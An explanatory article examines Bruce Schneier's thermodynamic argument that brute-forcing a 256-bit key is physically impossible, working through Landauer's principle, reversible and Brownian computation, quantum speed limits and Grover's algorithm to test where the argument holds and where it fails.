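# Schneier's argument that physics forbids brute-forcing a 256-bit key

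## The argument and its arithmetic

Encryption scrambles a message using a key, a secret string of bits that is also needed to unscramble it. Anyone without the key can still try to guess it, so the usual defence is to make the key so long that guessing is hopeless. In *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (1996), a handbook for programmers, the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier used thermodynamics to argue that no machine could count through every 256-bit key, because changing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy and even a star supplies too little for the whole count.

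The argument concerns symmetric ciphers, which use the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The best known is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which takes keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Each bit can be 0 or 1 independently of the others, so the key space, the set of all possible keys, has 2^n members for an n-bit key and doubles with every added bit. There are about 3.4×10^38 possible 128-bit keys and about 1.2×10^77 possible 256-bit keys. A brute-force attack tries keys one after another without using any weakness of the cipher. The attacker decrypts an intercepted message with a candidate key, checks whether the result makes sense, and tries the next key if it doesn't. The argument does not apply to public-key cryptography, in which a published key encrypts and a mathematically related secret key decrypts, because an attacker there can solve a mathematical problem, such as factoring a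 large number, instead of searching through the keys.

A limit taken from physics is appealing largely because forecasts about computing have a poor record. In the next section of the book, Schneier recalls a 1977 estimate by Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA public-key method, that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. A 129-digit number was factored in 1994. The second law of thermodynamics does not depend on progress in chips or algorithms, and readers took up the point at once. On 4 January 1996, after a member of the Cypherpunks mailing list likened limits on key length to the old belief that nobody would need more than 640K of memory, Goldberg (1996) replied with Schneier's passage in *Re: 2047 bit keys in PGP*, arguing that the limit here was the energy available in the universe, however fast technology grew.

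### What it costs to erase a bit

The minimum comes from Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM. *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (Landauer, 1961) models a bit as a particle that sits in one of two wells, left for 0 and right for 1, with a barrier between them. Resetting the bit means making the particle finish in the right-hand well wherever it began. Someone who knows the starting position can in principle do this without any net use of energy, either by leaving the particle alone if it is already on the right, or by pushing it over the barrier from the left and recovering the energy on the way down. But those are two different routines, and a computer normally applies the same operation whatever the data.

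Landauer showed that no single push can bring a particle to the same position from either of two starting positions without friction. Frictionless motion obeys the same laws when time runs backwards, so in the reversed process a particle starting at rest in one position could end up in either of two places, which deterministic mechanics rules out. A reset therefore needs friction, which produces heat.

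How much heat follows from counting states. In the statistical definition, entropy is S = k ln W, where W is the number of states a system may be in and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin. Before the reset the bit may be in either of two states, so S = k ln 2. Afterwards only one state is possible, and S = k ln 1 = 0. The second law does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at absolute temperature T gain that much by absorbing a quantity of heat

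Q ≥ kT ln 2 ≈ 0.693 kT.

Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, or 2.9×10^-21 joules at room temperature (300 K). Landauer added that his reasoning did not guarantee that any device could reach this minimum.

It took experimenters about fifty years to check Landauer's prediction. In *Information and thermodynamics*, Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) describe a nearly literal copy of Landauer's bit. A silica bead two micrometres across floats in water, and a laser beam that jumps between two points about a micrometre apart creates two wells, one of which holds the bead. To erase the bit, the team dimmed the laser, which lowered the barrier between the wells from more than 8 kT to about 2.2 kT. They then moved the water cell so that drag carried the bead towards the well marked 0, and raised the barrier again. They repeated this a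 few hundred times at each setting, starting equally often from each well, and computed the heat from the bead's recorded path.

Quick erasures gave off more heat than slow ones. The excess shrank roughly as one over the duration, and a fit extended to infinitely slow erasure gave 0.72 kT, against the theoretical kT ln 2, or 0.693 kT. The error bars on the averaged measurements were 0.15 kT, so the agreement is good but the test is not very precise. In some single runs, collisions with water molecules did part of the work, and the heat released was below the limit or even negative. The principle allows this because it constrains only the average. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, confirmed the same minimum with a bead held by a feedback system. Duration also matters for a key search, because kT ln 2 is the heat released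 by infinitely slow erasure and a fast machine needs more energy.

### From one bit to a star

Schneier uses a slightly different figure, an energy of kT without the factor ln 2, for every setting or clearing of a bit. This looks like an older rule of thumb. In *Zig Zag Path to Understanding*, Landauer (1994) recalled that in the 1950s it seemed natural to assign an energy of about kT to each elementary logic step, until the 1961 work traced the unavoidable energy loss to discarding information.

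A colder machine needs less energy per bit, so Schneier runs his ideal computer at the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, the afterglow of the Big Bang that fills all space. He used 3.2 K, but the modern value is 2.7 K. As he remarks, cooling the computer further gains nothing because it would require a heat pump. At a lower temperature T', the computer releases only kT' ln 2 per erased bit, but an ideal pump must do work to move that heat into surroundings at temperature T, which brings the total back to exactly kT ln 2.

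At 3.2 K, one bit change takes 4.4×10^-16 erg (an erg is a ten-millionth of a joule). The Sun gives off about 1.21×10^41 erg a year, enough for 2.7×10^56 bit changes. Since 2^187 is about 2.0×10^56, a year of sunlight could take a 187-bit counter through all its values. Schneier then imagines a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell that captures all of a star's light, collecting energy for 32 years. As 32 is 2^5, this adds five bits, and the count reaches 2^192 with no energy left over to test a single key. A typical supernova releases about 10^51 erg, which Schneier says could run a 219-bit counter. (The division gives 220 bits, or 227 with the neutrinos, which he sets aside and which carry off about a hundred times as much energy.) He concludes that nobody will find a 256-bit key by brute force before computers are made of "something other than matter and occupy something other than space."

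The passage is half-joking in tone. Schneier reprinted it in *The Doghouse* (2009) to mock a product with a 49,152-bit key. In the comments, he told a reader that the original chapter had already covered viruses and biochips as key-crackers, so he went for the extreme. He also said he would be happy for someone to update the physics.

The passage doesn't calculate the energy needed for 256 bits. Goldberg put it at more than 10^61 erg, the energy of about 10 billion supernovae. With the exact form of Landauer's principle and the modern value for the temperature, one erasure takes kT ln 2 = 2.6×10^-23 joules, and 2^256 erasures take 3.0×10^54 joules. The Sun radiates 1.21×10^34 joules a year, so it would need 2.5×10^20 years to radiate that much energy, about 18 billion times the present age of the universe.

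The usual corrections barely matter against a shortfall of that size. Replacing kT at 3.2 K with kT ln 2 at 2.7 K lowers the energy needed by about 40 percent. Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's post, objected that most counters change more than one bit per step. Going from 0111 to 1000, for example, changes four. But the average is two, because the last digit changes at every step, the one before it at every second step, the next at every fourth, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to 2. Another reader proposed a Gray code, an ordering of binary numbers in which neighbours differ in exactly one bit. Robinson replied that the circuit producing the code would still switch other bits inside. An attacker also finds the key halfway through on average, which halves the energy needed. Each of these corrections changes the result by the equivalent of about one bit of key length, and some of them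 cancel.

Using more computers does not change the total energy required, because a million computers that split the key space finish sooner but still try the same number of keys.

### 128 bits, and real machines

By the same calculation, thermodynamics does not forbid brute-forcing a 128-bit key. At room temperature, with no Dyson sphere or deep-space cooling, 2^128 erasures need at least 9.8×10^17 joules, or about 270 terawatt-hours. That is 31 gigawatts for a year, between one and two thousandths of the world's yearly energy production. The Sun emits as much in under three billionths of a second. This would be an absurd amount of energy to use on one key, but a large country could supply it.

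Schneier nevertheless told a commenter in 2009 that 128-bit searches on classical computers are impossible. If so, the reason is engineering rather than thermodynamics. His own book has a counterexample on the page before the thermodynamic argument. He imagines algae bred to test keys, a million per second in each cell, spread a metre deep over 200 square miles of sea. They would find a 128-bit key in just over a century.

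Bitcoin mining gives a better idea of what real hardware can do. Miners compete to find an input for which SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, gives an output below a set threshold, using specialised chips to try one input after another. Each trial, called a hash, is a fair stand-in for testing one key. Bitmain's *Antminer S23 Hyd. Product Manual* (2025) lists 580 trillion hashes a second at 5,510 watts, or 9.5 joules per trillion hashes. This matches the best figure among the 251 machines in D-Central's *ASIC Efficiency Frontier*, a vendor's database.

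One hash thus takes 9.5×10^-12 joules, 3.3 billion times the Landauer minimum for one bit at room temperature. Part of this gap comes from the many thousands of bit operations in a hash rather than from waste. At this rate, searching the 128-bit key space would use 3.2×10^27 joules, several million years of world energy production.

Time is the other obstacle. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) put the Bitcoin network, the largest guessing effort on Earth, at 1,038.6 exahashes (10^18 hashes) per second on 27 November 2026. That is 3.3×10^28 hashes a year, a little under 2^95. At one key per hash, the network could try every 94-bit key within a year, but would need about ten billion years to try every 128-bit key.

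| | 128-bit key | 256-bit key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keys to try | 3.4×10^38 | 1.2×10^77 |
| Minimum energy at 2.7 K, one erasure per key | 8.8×10^15 J | 3.0×10^54 J |
| Minimum energy at 300 K, one erasure per key | 9.8×10^17 J | 3.3×10^56 J |
| Energy at 9.5 J per trillion trials | 3.2×10^27 J | 1.1×10^66 J |
| Time for the whole Bitcoin network | 1.0×10^10 years | 3.5×10^48 years |

Inefficient hardware is what protects a 128-bit key from brute force. Present machines use nine or ten orders of magnitude more energy than the room-temperature minimum, and better chips can narrow that gap. If the assumptions behind the minimum hold, there would not be enough energy to brute-force a 256-bit key even with a perfect chip.

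### What the argument takes for granted

Schneier leaves most of these assumptions unstated. There are five that matter:

- Every step of the search erases a bit. Landauer's principle sets a price on erasure, whereas Schneier charges for every change. Landauer himself noted that resetting bits whose values are already known can in principle cost nothing, given a procedure made for the purpose, and reversible computation, in which every step can be undone, extends this to whole programs.
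- The surroundings stay at about 3 K. The minimum is proportional to temperature, and the universe cools as it expands.
- The energy budget is stellar. Schneier's largest source is one supernova. But 3.0×10^54 joules is what 25 billion Suns give off in ten billion years each, roughly the starlight of a large galaxy over that time. A galaxy is made of matter and occupies space, so his closing flourish goes further than his numbers do.
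- The key is uniformly random. In 1995 Ian Goldberg and David Wagner cracked the encryption in Netscape's browser because its random number generator produced far fewer different keys than the key length suggested. Keys that people make up are worse. David Schwartz, another commenter on Schneier's post, had run usability tests and found it nearly impossible to get 256 bits' worth of unpredictability out of ordinary users.
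- The attacker only guesses, one key at a time. Quantum search needs fewer steps than that, and cryptanalysis, the finding of weaknesses that break a cipher with less work than brute force, may avoid the count altogether.

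## Searching without erasing information

Adding one to a counter changes bits without erasing any. A two-bit counter passes through 00, 01, 10 and 11 and then returns to 00. Each state has exactly one predecessor, so a counter at 10 must have been at 01 one step earlier. If all four states are equally likely before a step, they are equally likely after it. The counter's entropy therefore stays at k ln 4, and the surroundings need not absorb any heat.

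The same is true of a 256-bit counter, with 2^256 states in place of four. The argument therefore fails as a strict theorem, because thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for counting. The assumption that every step must dissipate energy goes back at least to a 1949 lecture by John von Neumann, who said that each elementary decision and each transmission of a unit of information dissipates at least kT ln 2. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, quoted the lecture in *The Thermodynamics of Computation* (1982). He suspected that people had confused creating entropy, which is irreversible, with moving it from one place to another.

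### Gates that can run backwards

Ordinary chips erase information while they count, because their gates map different inputs to the same output. A NAND gate takes two bits and gives 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. An output of 1 could have come from 00, 01 or 10. If all four inputs are equally likely, two bits of information go in and 0.81 come out, so discarding the inputs releases at least 1.19 kT ln 2 of heat on average.

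The Toffoli gate, named after the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli, has three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if the first two are both 1. When the third input is set to 1, the third output is the NAND of the first two inputs.

| Inputs | NAND gate | Toffoli gate, third input 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | 1 | 001 |
| 01 | 1 | 011 |
| 10 | 1 | 101 |
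| 11 | 0 | 110 |

No two entries in the last column are the same, and a second pass through the gate restores the original bits. Toffoli gates can compute NAND, which is enough to build any logic circuit, though they leave extra output bits. The two-bit counter needs only two reversible operations. The first flips the left digit if the right digit is 1, and the second flips the right digit. They turn 01 into 11 and then into 10.

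### Testing a key

A search also has to test each key, and each test fills memory with intermediate values. The machine could keep them all, but Landauer had pointed out that this only postpones the erasure until memory is full. Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, showed how to avoid this erasure. The leftover values are not random, and the computation that produced them can also remove them if it runs in reverse.

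Suppose the attacker has one block of a message in both plain and encrypted form. The machine holds a candidate key, a blank work area and an answer bit set to 0. Using reversible gates, it encrypts the plain block with the candidate key, keeps every intermediate value, and compares the result with the encrypted block, getting 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It copies this bit into the answer bit, which erases nothing because the answer bit was known to be 0. Then it runs the comparison and encryption backwards, gate by gate, until the work area is blank again, leaving only the key and the answer.

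If the key was wrong, the answer bit is still 0 and ready for the next test. The machine adds one to the key and starts again. It can go through the entire key space this way without erasing any bits.

Bennett's method takes about twice as many steps as an ordinary computation and needs temporary storage for the intermediate values. A key test needs only modest storage. In *Thermodynamic Analysis of Classical and Quantum Search Algorithms* (2017), a study from the US standards institute NIST, Perlner and Liu assume that the test uses about 1,000 bits of memory and 3 million gates, arranged in 100,000 successive layers.

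The method has a general weakness that does not affect key search. Condon, Doty and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits*, note that a reversible machine cannot efficiently get rid of its input after computing a one-way function, meaning one that is easy to compute and hard to invert. Encrypting a known block is a one-way function of the key, but a key search needs to keep the key anyway, because it adds one to it to get the next candidate.

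### The objection and the hardware

Readers raised this objection within months of the book's second edition. In April 1996 a member of the Cypherpunks list calculated that a 256-bit search would take the energy of 509,485,193 supernovas, evidently including the energy carried by neutrinos, and asked whether this limit could be avoided in theory. In *key bit lengths*, Tim May (1996) named two possibilities, reversible computing and quantum computing, but said he was sceptical. Ian Goldberg had relied on Schneier's passage in January 1996, but in *septillion operations per second*, Goldberg (2001) told a different mailing list that the explanation "isn't correct" and that people should look up reversible computing.

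The standard reply is that no such machine exists. In *GPG's vulnerability to brute force*, posted to a mailing list for users of the encryption program GnuPG, Robert Hansen (2014) called adiabatic computing, in which circuits change their voltages gradually and recover part of the energy, "a complete no-go" so far. He also offered an argument from principle, asking what a bit that now reads 1 was before. The answer depends on the operation. If a coin toss overwrote the bit, nobody can tell, but if the bit was flipped, it was 0. Hansen was right about the computers of 2014, but his example doesn't refute the theory.

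Hardware has improved only a little since then. *Ballistic reversible gates matched to bit storage*, a 2018 paper on superconducting logic, cites a measurement of 10^-20 joules per switch in a superconducting cell, about 180 kT at its working temperature of 4 K. It also cites a working reversible gate made of many such cells. The best measured figure is now below Landauer's limit. In *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit*, Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov (2025) sent bits, stored as tiny whirls of current, around a ring of 256 superconducting junctions at 4.2 K. Moving a bit past one junction took less than kT ln 2 as long as the bits circled no more than about 1.4 billion times a second. However, this ring performs no logic. A second ring, which included components intended for reversible logic, used about 16 times the limit.

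Silicon is further behind. In August 2025 the London start-up Vaire tested a reversible chip called Ice River, which used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. That saving is very small compared with the gap between today's chips and the Landauer minimum. In *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, Loss (2026) estimates that adiabatic silicon circuits move thousands of kT per logic node at room temperature and recover only part of it. Loss proposes logic based on electron spins instead. With the losses assumed for an existing device, a gate would use about 100 kT ln 2 at 4 K, and a better device might get below kT ln 2. Nobody has built such a gate. Condon and colleagues judge that reversible devices are not yet ready for widespread use.

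So Hansen's reply still holds for machines that could search for keys, but it doesn't establish Schneier's argument, which was meant to hold for every machine anyone could ever build.

### Does error correction bring erasure back?

Real components make errors, and correcting an error erases information because right and wrong bits end up in the same state. Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues analyzed what happens without correction in *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation* (1996). In their model, every bit flips with probability p at every step, and the machine gets no new blank bits after the start. Reversible gates preserve information, but each round of noise leaves at most (1 − 2p)² of it. With p at 1 percent, less than 2 percent of the information is left after 100 steps. A steady supply of blank bits removes this limit, but a machine that reuses its memory can get them only by erasing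 used bits.

A reversible search must therefore still erase some information, and the amount depends on the error rate. A bit that flips with probability p gains −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of entropy per step, which the machine must eventually remove. At p = 10^-6 this is only 0.00002 bits. But on Perlner and Liu's figures, a key test exposes 1,000 bits to noise over 100,000 layers, which gives 100 million chances of error and about 2,000 erasures per key, compared with one in Schneier's count. By this estimate, a reversible search erases less than Schneier assumed only if the error rate is below about 3×10^-10 per bit per step.

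Physics seems to allow much lower error rates than that. If an energy barrier holds each bit in place, the chance that heat pushes the bit over it falls exponentially with the barrier's height. Searching the whole 256-bit key space involves about 10^85 chances of error, and a barrier of roughly 200 kT would make even one error unlikely. Bennett puts a typical chemical bond at about 100 kT at room temperature, and the same bond is a larger multiple of kT in a colder machine. Bits could still tunnel through the barrier, though heavier parts would make this less likely. *Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything*, a 2021 paper on noisy parallel machines, leaves open whether a serial machine, which disturbs only a few bits at a time, could compute reliably for long without fresh bits.

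Quantum computers are more vulnerable to heat because they rely on constant error correction, which produces it. *Thermodynamic limitations on fault-tolerant quantum computing* (2024) finds that this heat raises the error rate, which then requires more correction. The error rate stabilizes if the computer is cooled faster than a certain rate, but otherwise it keeps rising.

### The price of going slowly

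A machine that erases nothing still needs something to move it forward, though in principle its own momentum could be enough. Bennett's 1982 review describes a computer made of colliding billiard balls that uses no energy, but each collision roughly doubles any error in a ball's path. An initial error of one part in 10^15 ruins the computation after a few dozen collisions. Even with perfect balls, shifting gravity from turbulence in nearby stars would ruin it within a few hundred.

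Bennett's more realistic alternative is the Brownian computer, in which random thermal motion drives the computation. Its parts jiggle constantly, but they can only carry out the next gate or undo the last one. The enzyme that copies DNA into RNA in living cells works in a similar way. It sometimes steps backwards, but the surrounding chemistry pushes it forward at about 30 nucleotides a second, dissipating about 20 kT per nucleotide.

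Without a driving force, such a machine steps forward and backward at random, and a computation of G gates takes about G² steps. If the machine dissipates energy ε per gate, forward steps become e^(ε/kT) times as frequent as backward ones. At 0.1 kT per gate, it takes about 11 steps forward for every 10 back. For small ε, the net speed is proportional to ε, so halving the energy per gate halves the speed.

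Perlner and Liu use this to derive a minimum energy. Quantum mechanics limits thermal motion to about 4kT/h steps per second, where h is Planck's constant, and a net advance of G gates takes about G × kT/ε steps. The temperature cancels out, so the time t must exceed hG/4ε. If small constants are dropped and ħ is written for h/2π, the energy per gate, ε, is at least about ħG/t, and the whole computation needs at least about ħG²/t.

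If a key test counts as one gate, this means an energy of ħN²/t for a single machine to search N keys. Splitting the keys among M machines lowers the total to ħN²/(Mt), since each machine has fewer keys to test and can run more slowly. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes the same approach, replacing a few fast chips with many slow ones, as the most promising use of reversible chips in AI.

Perlner and Liu found that a key search can use less energy if the machine doesn't drive the search forward. The order of the keys doesn't matter, so the machine can move through them at random. Along a single line of N keys, this would take N² steps. But if the machine picks the key bit by bit, the choices form a tree, and a random walk reaches the right key after at most about 4N log₂ N steps. The machine then spends energy only at the beginning, to prepare its memory, and at the end, to keep the walk from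 drifting away from the answer.

Preparing the memory costs about kT per bit. To cover N keys in time t, M small machines must each get through N/M of them, which requires a temperature of at least kT ≈ ħN/(Mt). Multiplying by M gives

E ≈ ħN/t.

The energy does not depend on the number of machines, and it grows in proportion to the number of keys rather than the square of that number. Perlner and Liu get the same N/t for a Brownian machine running Grover's algorithm, a quantum search that needs only about √N steps. In this idealised setting, the quantum computer saves no energy.

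Researchers disagree about whether a Brownian computer is truly reversible, since its state spreads out over all the possibilities like a gas expanding into a box. *Thermodynamic cost of Brownian computers in the stochastic thermodynamics of resetting*, a 2023 paper, gives the entropy involved as k times the logarithm of the number of states. For one machine searching 2^256 keys with 3 million gates per test, a reset is equivalent to about 280 erasures. The objection may well be right, but it adds only those 280 erasures to the search, compared with the 2^256 that Schneier counted.

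The price of memory matters much more. Perlner and Liu assumed that one bit of memory cost the same as 10^15 kT of electricity. At that price, for the same money, the random walk covers about 2^14 times fewer keys than a reversible machine with a push. If memory became as cheap as physics allows, the random walk would instead cover about 2^11 times more.

### A 256-bit search on sunlight

What follows is an order-of-magnitude estimate with constants and logarithms dropped. A machine with power P spends E = Pt, and setting this equal to ħN/t gives

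t ≈ √(ħN/P), with a memory of M ≈ Pt/kT bits.

For N = 2^256, ħN is 1.2×10^43 joule-seconds. If key tests required no resources, a search powered by the Sun's entire output of 3.8×10^26 watts would take 1.8×10^8 seconds, or about 6 years, and use 7×10^34 joules. Schneier's method of one erasure per key needs 4×10^19 times as much energy. But at 2.7 K, the machine that avoids erasure would need about 2×10^57 bits of memory. The Sun's mass divided by the mass of a hydrogen atom is 1.2×10^57, so this is between one and two bits for every atom in the Sun.

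Perlner and Liu's formulas account for key tests by multiplying the energy by the memory, gates and layers each test uses, or 10^3 × 3×10^6 × 10^5 = 3×10^14. Time and memory each grow by the square root of that product, about 17 million. Grover's algorithm avoids the memory factor.

| | Free key tests | Perlner and Liu's test costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 6 years | 100 million years |
| Energy | 7×10^34 J | 1.2×10^42 J |
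| Memory at 2.7 K | 2×10^57 bits | 3×10^64 bits |
| Suns needed, at one bit per atom | 1.5 | 27 million |

Including the omitted factors would mostly make the search harder. For example, the bound for the random walk allows about 1,000 steps per key, which alone could make the search thirty times as long.

An attacker could use less memory by running the search for longer or the machine warmer, since heat makes its parts move faster. Over ten billion years at room temperature, the search would need about 3×10^60 bits of memory, including key testing. It would take a ten-thousandth of the Sun's power output, but at one bit per atom, the machine would need more atoms than 2,000 Suns contain. A reversible search of a 256-bit key space would therefore be limited by the matter available to build the computer rather than by energy.

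## Quantum search and the limits set by time and matter

Quantum mechanics limits how fast anything can change, which restricts a reversible search even if it loses no energy. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible level, needs at least h/4E seconds to reach a state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from its starting state. One joule therefore allows at most 6×10^33 steps per second. The machine must hold this energy while it runs but, unlike Landauer's minimum, the energy isn't lost.

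The number of steps a machine can take depends on its energy multiplied by time. Schneier calculates that the sun's energy output for a year could run a 187-bit counter through all its values, but a machine that held all that energy for another year could take up to 2^250 steps.

### How many steps matter allows

Matter holds far more energy than sunlight. In 1962 Hans Bremermann combined E = mc² with quantum uncertainty to derive a maximum computing rate of c²/h, or 1.36×10^50 steps per second per kilogram. At this rate, a computer with the mass of the Earth would run through 2^256 states in about two minutes. The Margolus-Levitin bound is four times as high, so an asteroid with a ten-thousandth of the Moon's mass could finish the count in a year. Both figures assume that all of the mass takes part in the computation as energy, but in any real computer nearly all of it is in atomic nuclei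 and takes no part.

Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, applied the Margolus-Levitin bound to the observable universe and estimated that it could have performed at most about 10^122 (2^405) operations since the Big Bang.

Jerry Leichter, a contributor to a cryptography mailing list, considered a smaller region, the space within 100 light-years, because a computation that lasts 100 years cannot involve anything farther away. Finney (2009), in *Ultimate limits to computation*, quoted Leichter's first guess that this region allowed between 2^128 and 2^256 bit flips, closer to the lower figure, which would have ruled out a 256-bit search. But Leichter (2015), in *information, Shannon, and quantum mechanics*, reported a physicist's later, better estimate of 2^315 and accepted that a 256-bit key "can be broken in principle" within a century.

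Leichter doesn't name the physicist or give the derivation, but the number is plausible. Stars and gas near the Sun average roughly 0.1 solar masses per cubic parsec, or about 12,000 solar masses within 100 light-years. The Margolus-Levitin bound limits that much mass to 2^314 steps in a century.

Even these limits may not be absolute. In 2017 the physicist Stephen Jordan described quantum systems whose energy does not limit how fast they can compute. He argued that deriving a speed limit also requires assumptions about how densely information can be packed and how fast it can travel.

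### Grover's algorithm

All of these counts assume one step per key. A quantum computer needs only about the square root of that number of steps, using an algorithm Lov Grover published in 1996 in *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search*. In *On the practical cost of Grover for AES key recovery*, a 2024 paper from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, Sarah D. and Peter C. say that Grover's algorithm is in most cases the best known quantum attack on the keys of ciphers like AES.

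A quantum memory can be in a combination of many bit strings at once. Each string has an amplitude, which in this algorithm is a positive or negative number, and the chance of reading out a string is the square of its amplitude. To search N keys, the computer does the following:

1. It gives every key the same amplitude, 1/√N.
2. It runs the oracle, the part of the algorithm that tests whether a key is correct. The oracle reverses the sign of the correct key's amplitude and leaves the others alone.
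3. It reflects every amplitude about the average, so that an amplitude a becomes 2m − a, where m is the average of them all.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 about (π/4)√N times and reads out the memory.

With four keys, each amplitude starts at 1/2. The oracle changes the correct key's amplitude to −1/2, which lowers the average to 1/4. Reflecting each amplitude about this average gives 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 = 0 for each wrong key and 2 × 1/4 + 1/2 = 1 for the correct key, so one oracle call finds it with certainty.

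With a larger number of keys, N, each round adds at most about 2/√N to the correct amplitude. Each round turns the computer's state through an angle of 2/√N towards the correct key, and the search needs a quarter turn in total. Further rounds would lower the chance of success. A 256-bit key takes 2.7×10^38 rounds, a little under 2^128. The rounds have to run one after another because each works on the amplitudes left by the previous one.

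### Why more machines help so little

Zalka (1997), in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*, proved that no quantum algorithm has a better chance than Grover's of finding the key with the same number of oracle calls. The proof compares two runs of an algorithm, one with the real oracle and one with a dummy that rejects every key. Each call can increase the distance between the two states by at most twice the amplitude on the correct key. The squared amplitudes sum to 1, so no algorithm can put a large amplitude on every key at once. Summed over all N possible keys, the squared distance between the two states after T calls is at most 4T².

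Finding the key with certainty, whichever one it is, requires the sum to reach about 2N. This gives T ≥ √(N/2), or 0.71√N, which is close to Grover's 0.79√N. Zalka's refinement raises the bound to match Grover's figure. The proof treats the oracle as a black box, so it does not cover attacks that use the cipher's inner workings.

With S oracles running at once, the limit on the sum becomes 4ST². A hundred machines are therefore only ten times faster than one, even if they share quantum states. This is no better than dividing the keys among separate Grover searches. *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm and its applications* (2026) presents a hybrid scheme that does slightly better, but its time scales the same way with the number of machines.

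In April 2026 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda worked through an example in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*. Splitting a 128-bit search among 2^16 quantum computers shortens each one's work from 2^64 steps to 2^56 but raises the total to 2^72. If each gate takes a microsecond and the attacker will wait ten years, the search needs about 2^47 quantum computers, or 140 trillion. For the same wait, the number of machines grows in proportion to the number of possible keys, so a 256-bit search would need about 2^175, several hundred times the number of atoms in the Earth.

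Zalka's result also shows that Finney's post overestimated quantum search. Finney imagined 10^25 nanocomputers on a disk in space, enough to search a 128-bit key space in four months, and suggested that they could break a 256-bit key if they worked as one enormous quantum computer. In four months, each processor could run about 10^13 key tests in a row, so the whole disk could break a key of about 170 bits.

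### The energy of a quantum search

Schneier's argument was about energy, and until recently nobody had a tight energy limit for quantum search that did not depend on the design of the machine. Riedinger (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search*, derives one. The starting point is the energy an irreversible machine needs to find an n-bit key with probability P in time t:

E ≥ 2^n P (kT ln 2 + h/4t) + 2n kT ln 2.

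The bracket contains Landauer's minimum energy for one erasure per key and the Margolus-Levitin energy needed to go through the keys in the available time. The last term is the energy needed to prepare the memory. At 2.7 K, the erasure term dominates in any search longer than a few trillionths of a second.

Neither limit does much to restrict a quantum search, which need not erase anything between setup and readout. Its state also makes only one full change, from the starting state to the correct key. Riedinger therefore looks at the energy levels involved. A machine that begins with a fixed amount of work W cannot reach states with more energy than that, and the available energy determines how fast its amplitudes can change. The starting state contains the correct key with an amplitude of only 1/√(2^n), which makes the change slow. The result is

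W ≥ √(2^n P − 1) · ħ/t.

For large n, certain success takes π/2 times as much. Riedinger also describes a "ballistic" machine that comes very close to the limit. Its starting state and the state for the correct key have the same energy, and the machine drifts from one to the other without control pulses. A Grover search run gate by gate needs about π times as much energy to finish in the same time.

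Riedinger then asks how long a key must be for an ideal quantum attacker to have no better chance than an irreversible machine with the same energy and time.

| Scenario | Energy | Time | Chance of success | Key, irreversible machine | Key, quantum machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 MW data centre, 300 K | 10^16 J | 5 years | 1% | 128 bits | 394 bits |
| Dyson sphere, 2.7 K | 8×10^43 J | 5 billion years | 3×10^-11 | 256 bits | 667 bits |
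| All matter within the cosmic horizon | 4.6×10^69 J | 100 trillion years | 10^-12 | – | 872 bits |

The second row supports Schneier. An irreversible machine using all the light the Sun has yet to emit would have about a one in 30 billion chance of finding a 256-bit key. But by Riedinger's formula, an ideal quantum machine in the 65 MW data centre would find the key in 0.03 seconds, using about half a kilowatt-hour. On a Dyson sphere, it would find a 512-bit key in about seven years. The usual advice against quantum attack is to double key lengths, but Riedinger concludes that this does not restore the original security in thermodynamic terms, and that key lengths should roughly triple.

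The third row concerns the cosmic horizon, the distance beyond which the accelerating expansion of space prevents anything from ever reaching us. If an attacker converted all the matter inside it to energy and ran one quantum computer until stars stopped forming, the longest key it could find with certainty would have about 830 bits. That is roughly twice Lloyd's 405, as expected, because a quantum search needs only the square root of the number of steps a classical search needs.

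### AES is not a free oracle

Riedinger assumes that a suitable oracle is available and requires no resources. In the ballistic machine, the correct key has a special energy level from the outset. A real attacker doesn't know which key that is and has to find it by running the cipher.

Jaques, Naehrig and colleagues (2019), in *Implementing Grover oracles for quantum key search on AES and LowMC*, designed quantum circuits for this search. Their AES-256 oracle encrypts three known blocks, since about 2^128 different keys would encrypt any single block to the same ciphertext. It compares the results with the intercepted blocks and then clears its memory by Bennett's method. One call takes about 1.8 million gates in 3,347 successive layers, on 6,913 logical qubits (error-corrected quantum bits, each built from many physical ones). The whole search takes 4.9×10^44 gates in 8.9×10^41 layers.

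To finish that many layers in 0.03 seconds, the machine would have to complete each one in 3×10^-44 seconds. This is shorter than the Planck time, below which known physics no longer applies. So 0.03 seconds is a correct lower limit for an ideal oracle, but not an estimate of how long a search for an AES key would take.

NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)* gives 2^96 sequential gates per millennium as its most generous speed, for atom-sized qubits with signals travelling between them at the speed of light. At that speed, a single quantum computer would need about 10^16 years to search for a 256-bit key. Finishing within a millennium would take 4×10^25 such machines.

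NIST expects the quantum computers now envisioned to perform 2^40 gates in sequence per year. To finish within a year at that speed, a search must be split into so many parallel parts that Jaques and colleagues estimate a total of about 2^245 gates. NIST's estimate for a classical search is 2^272. The quantum attacker would therefore use about 100 million times fewer gates, but NIST notes that each quantum gate could cost billions or trillions of times as much as a classical one.

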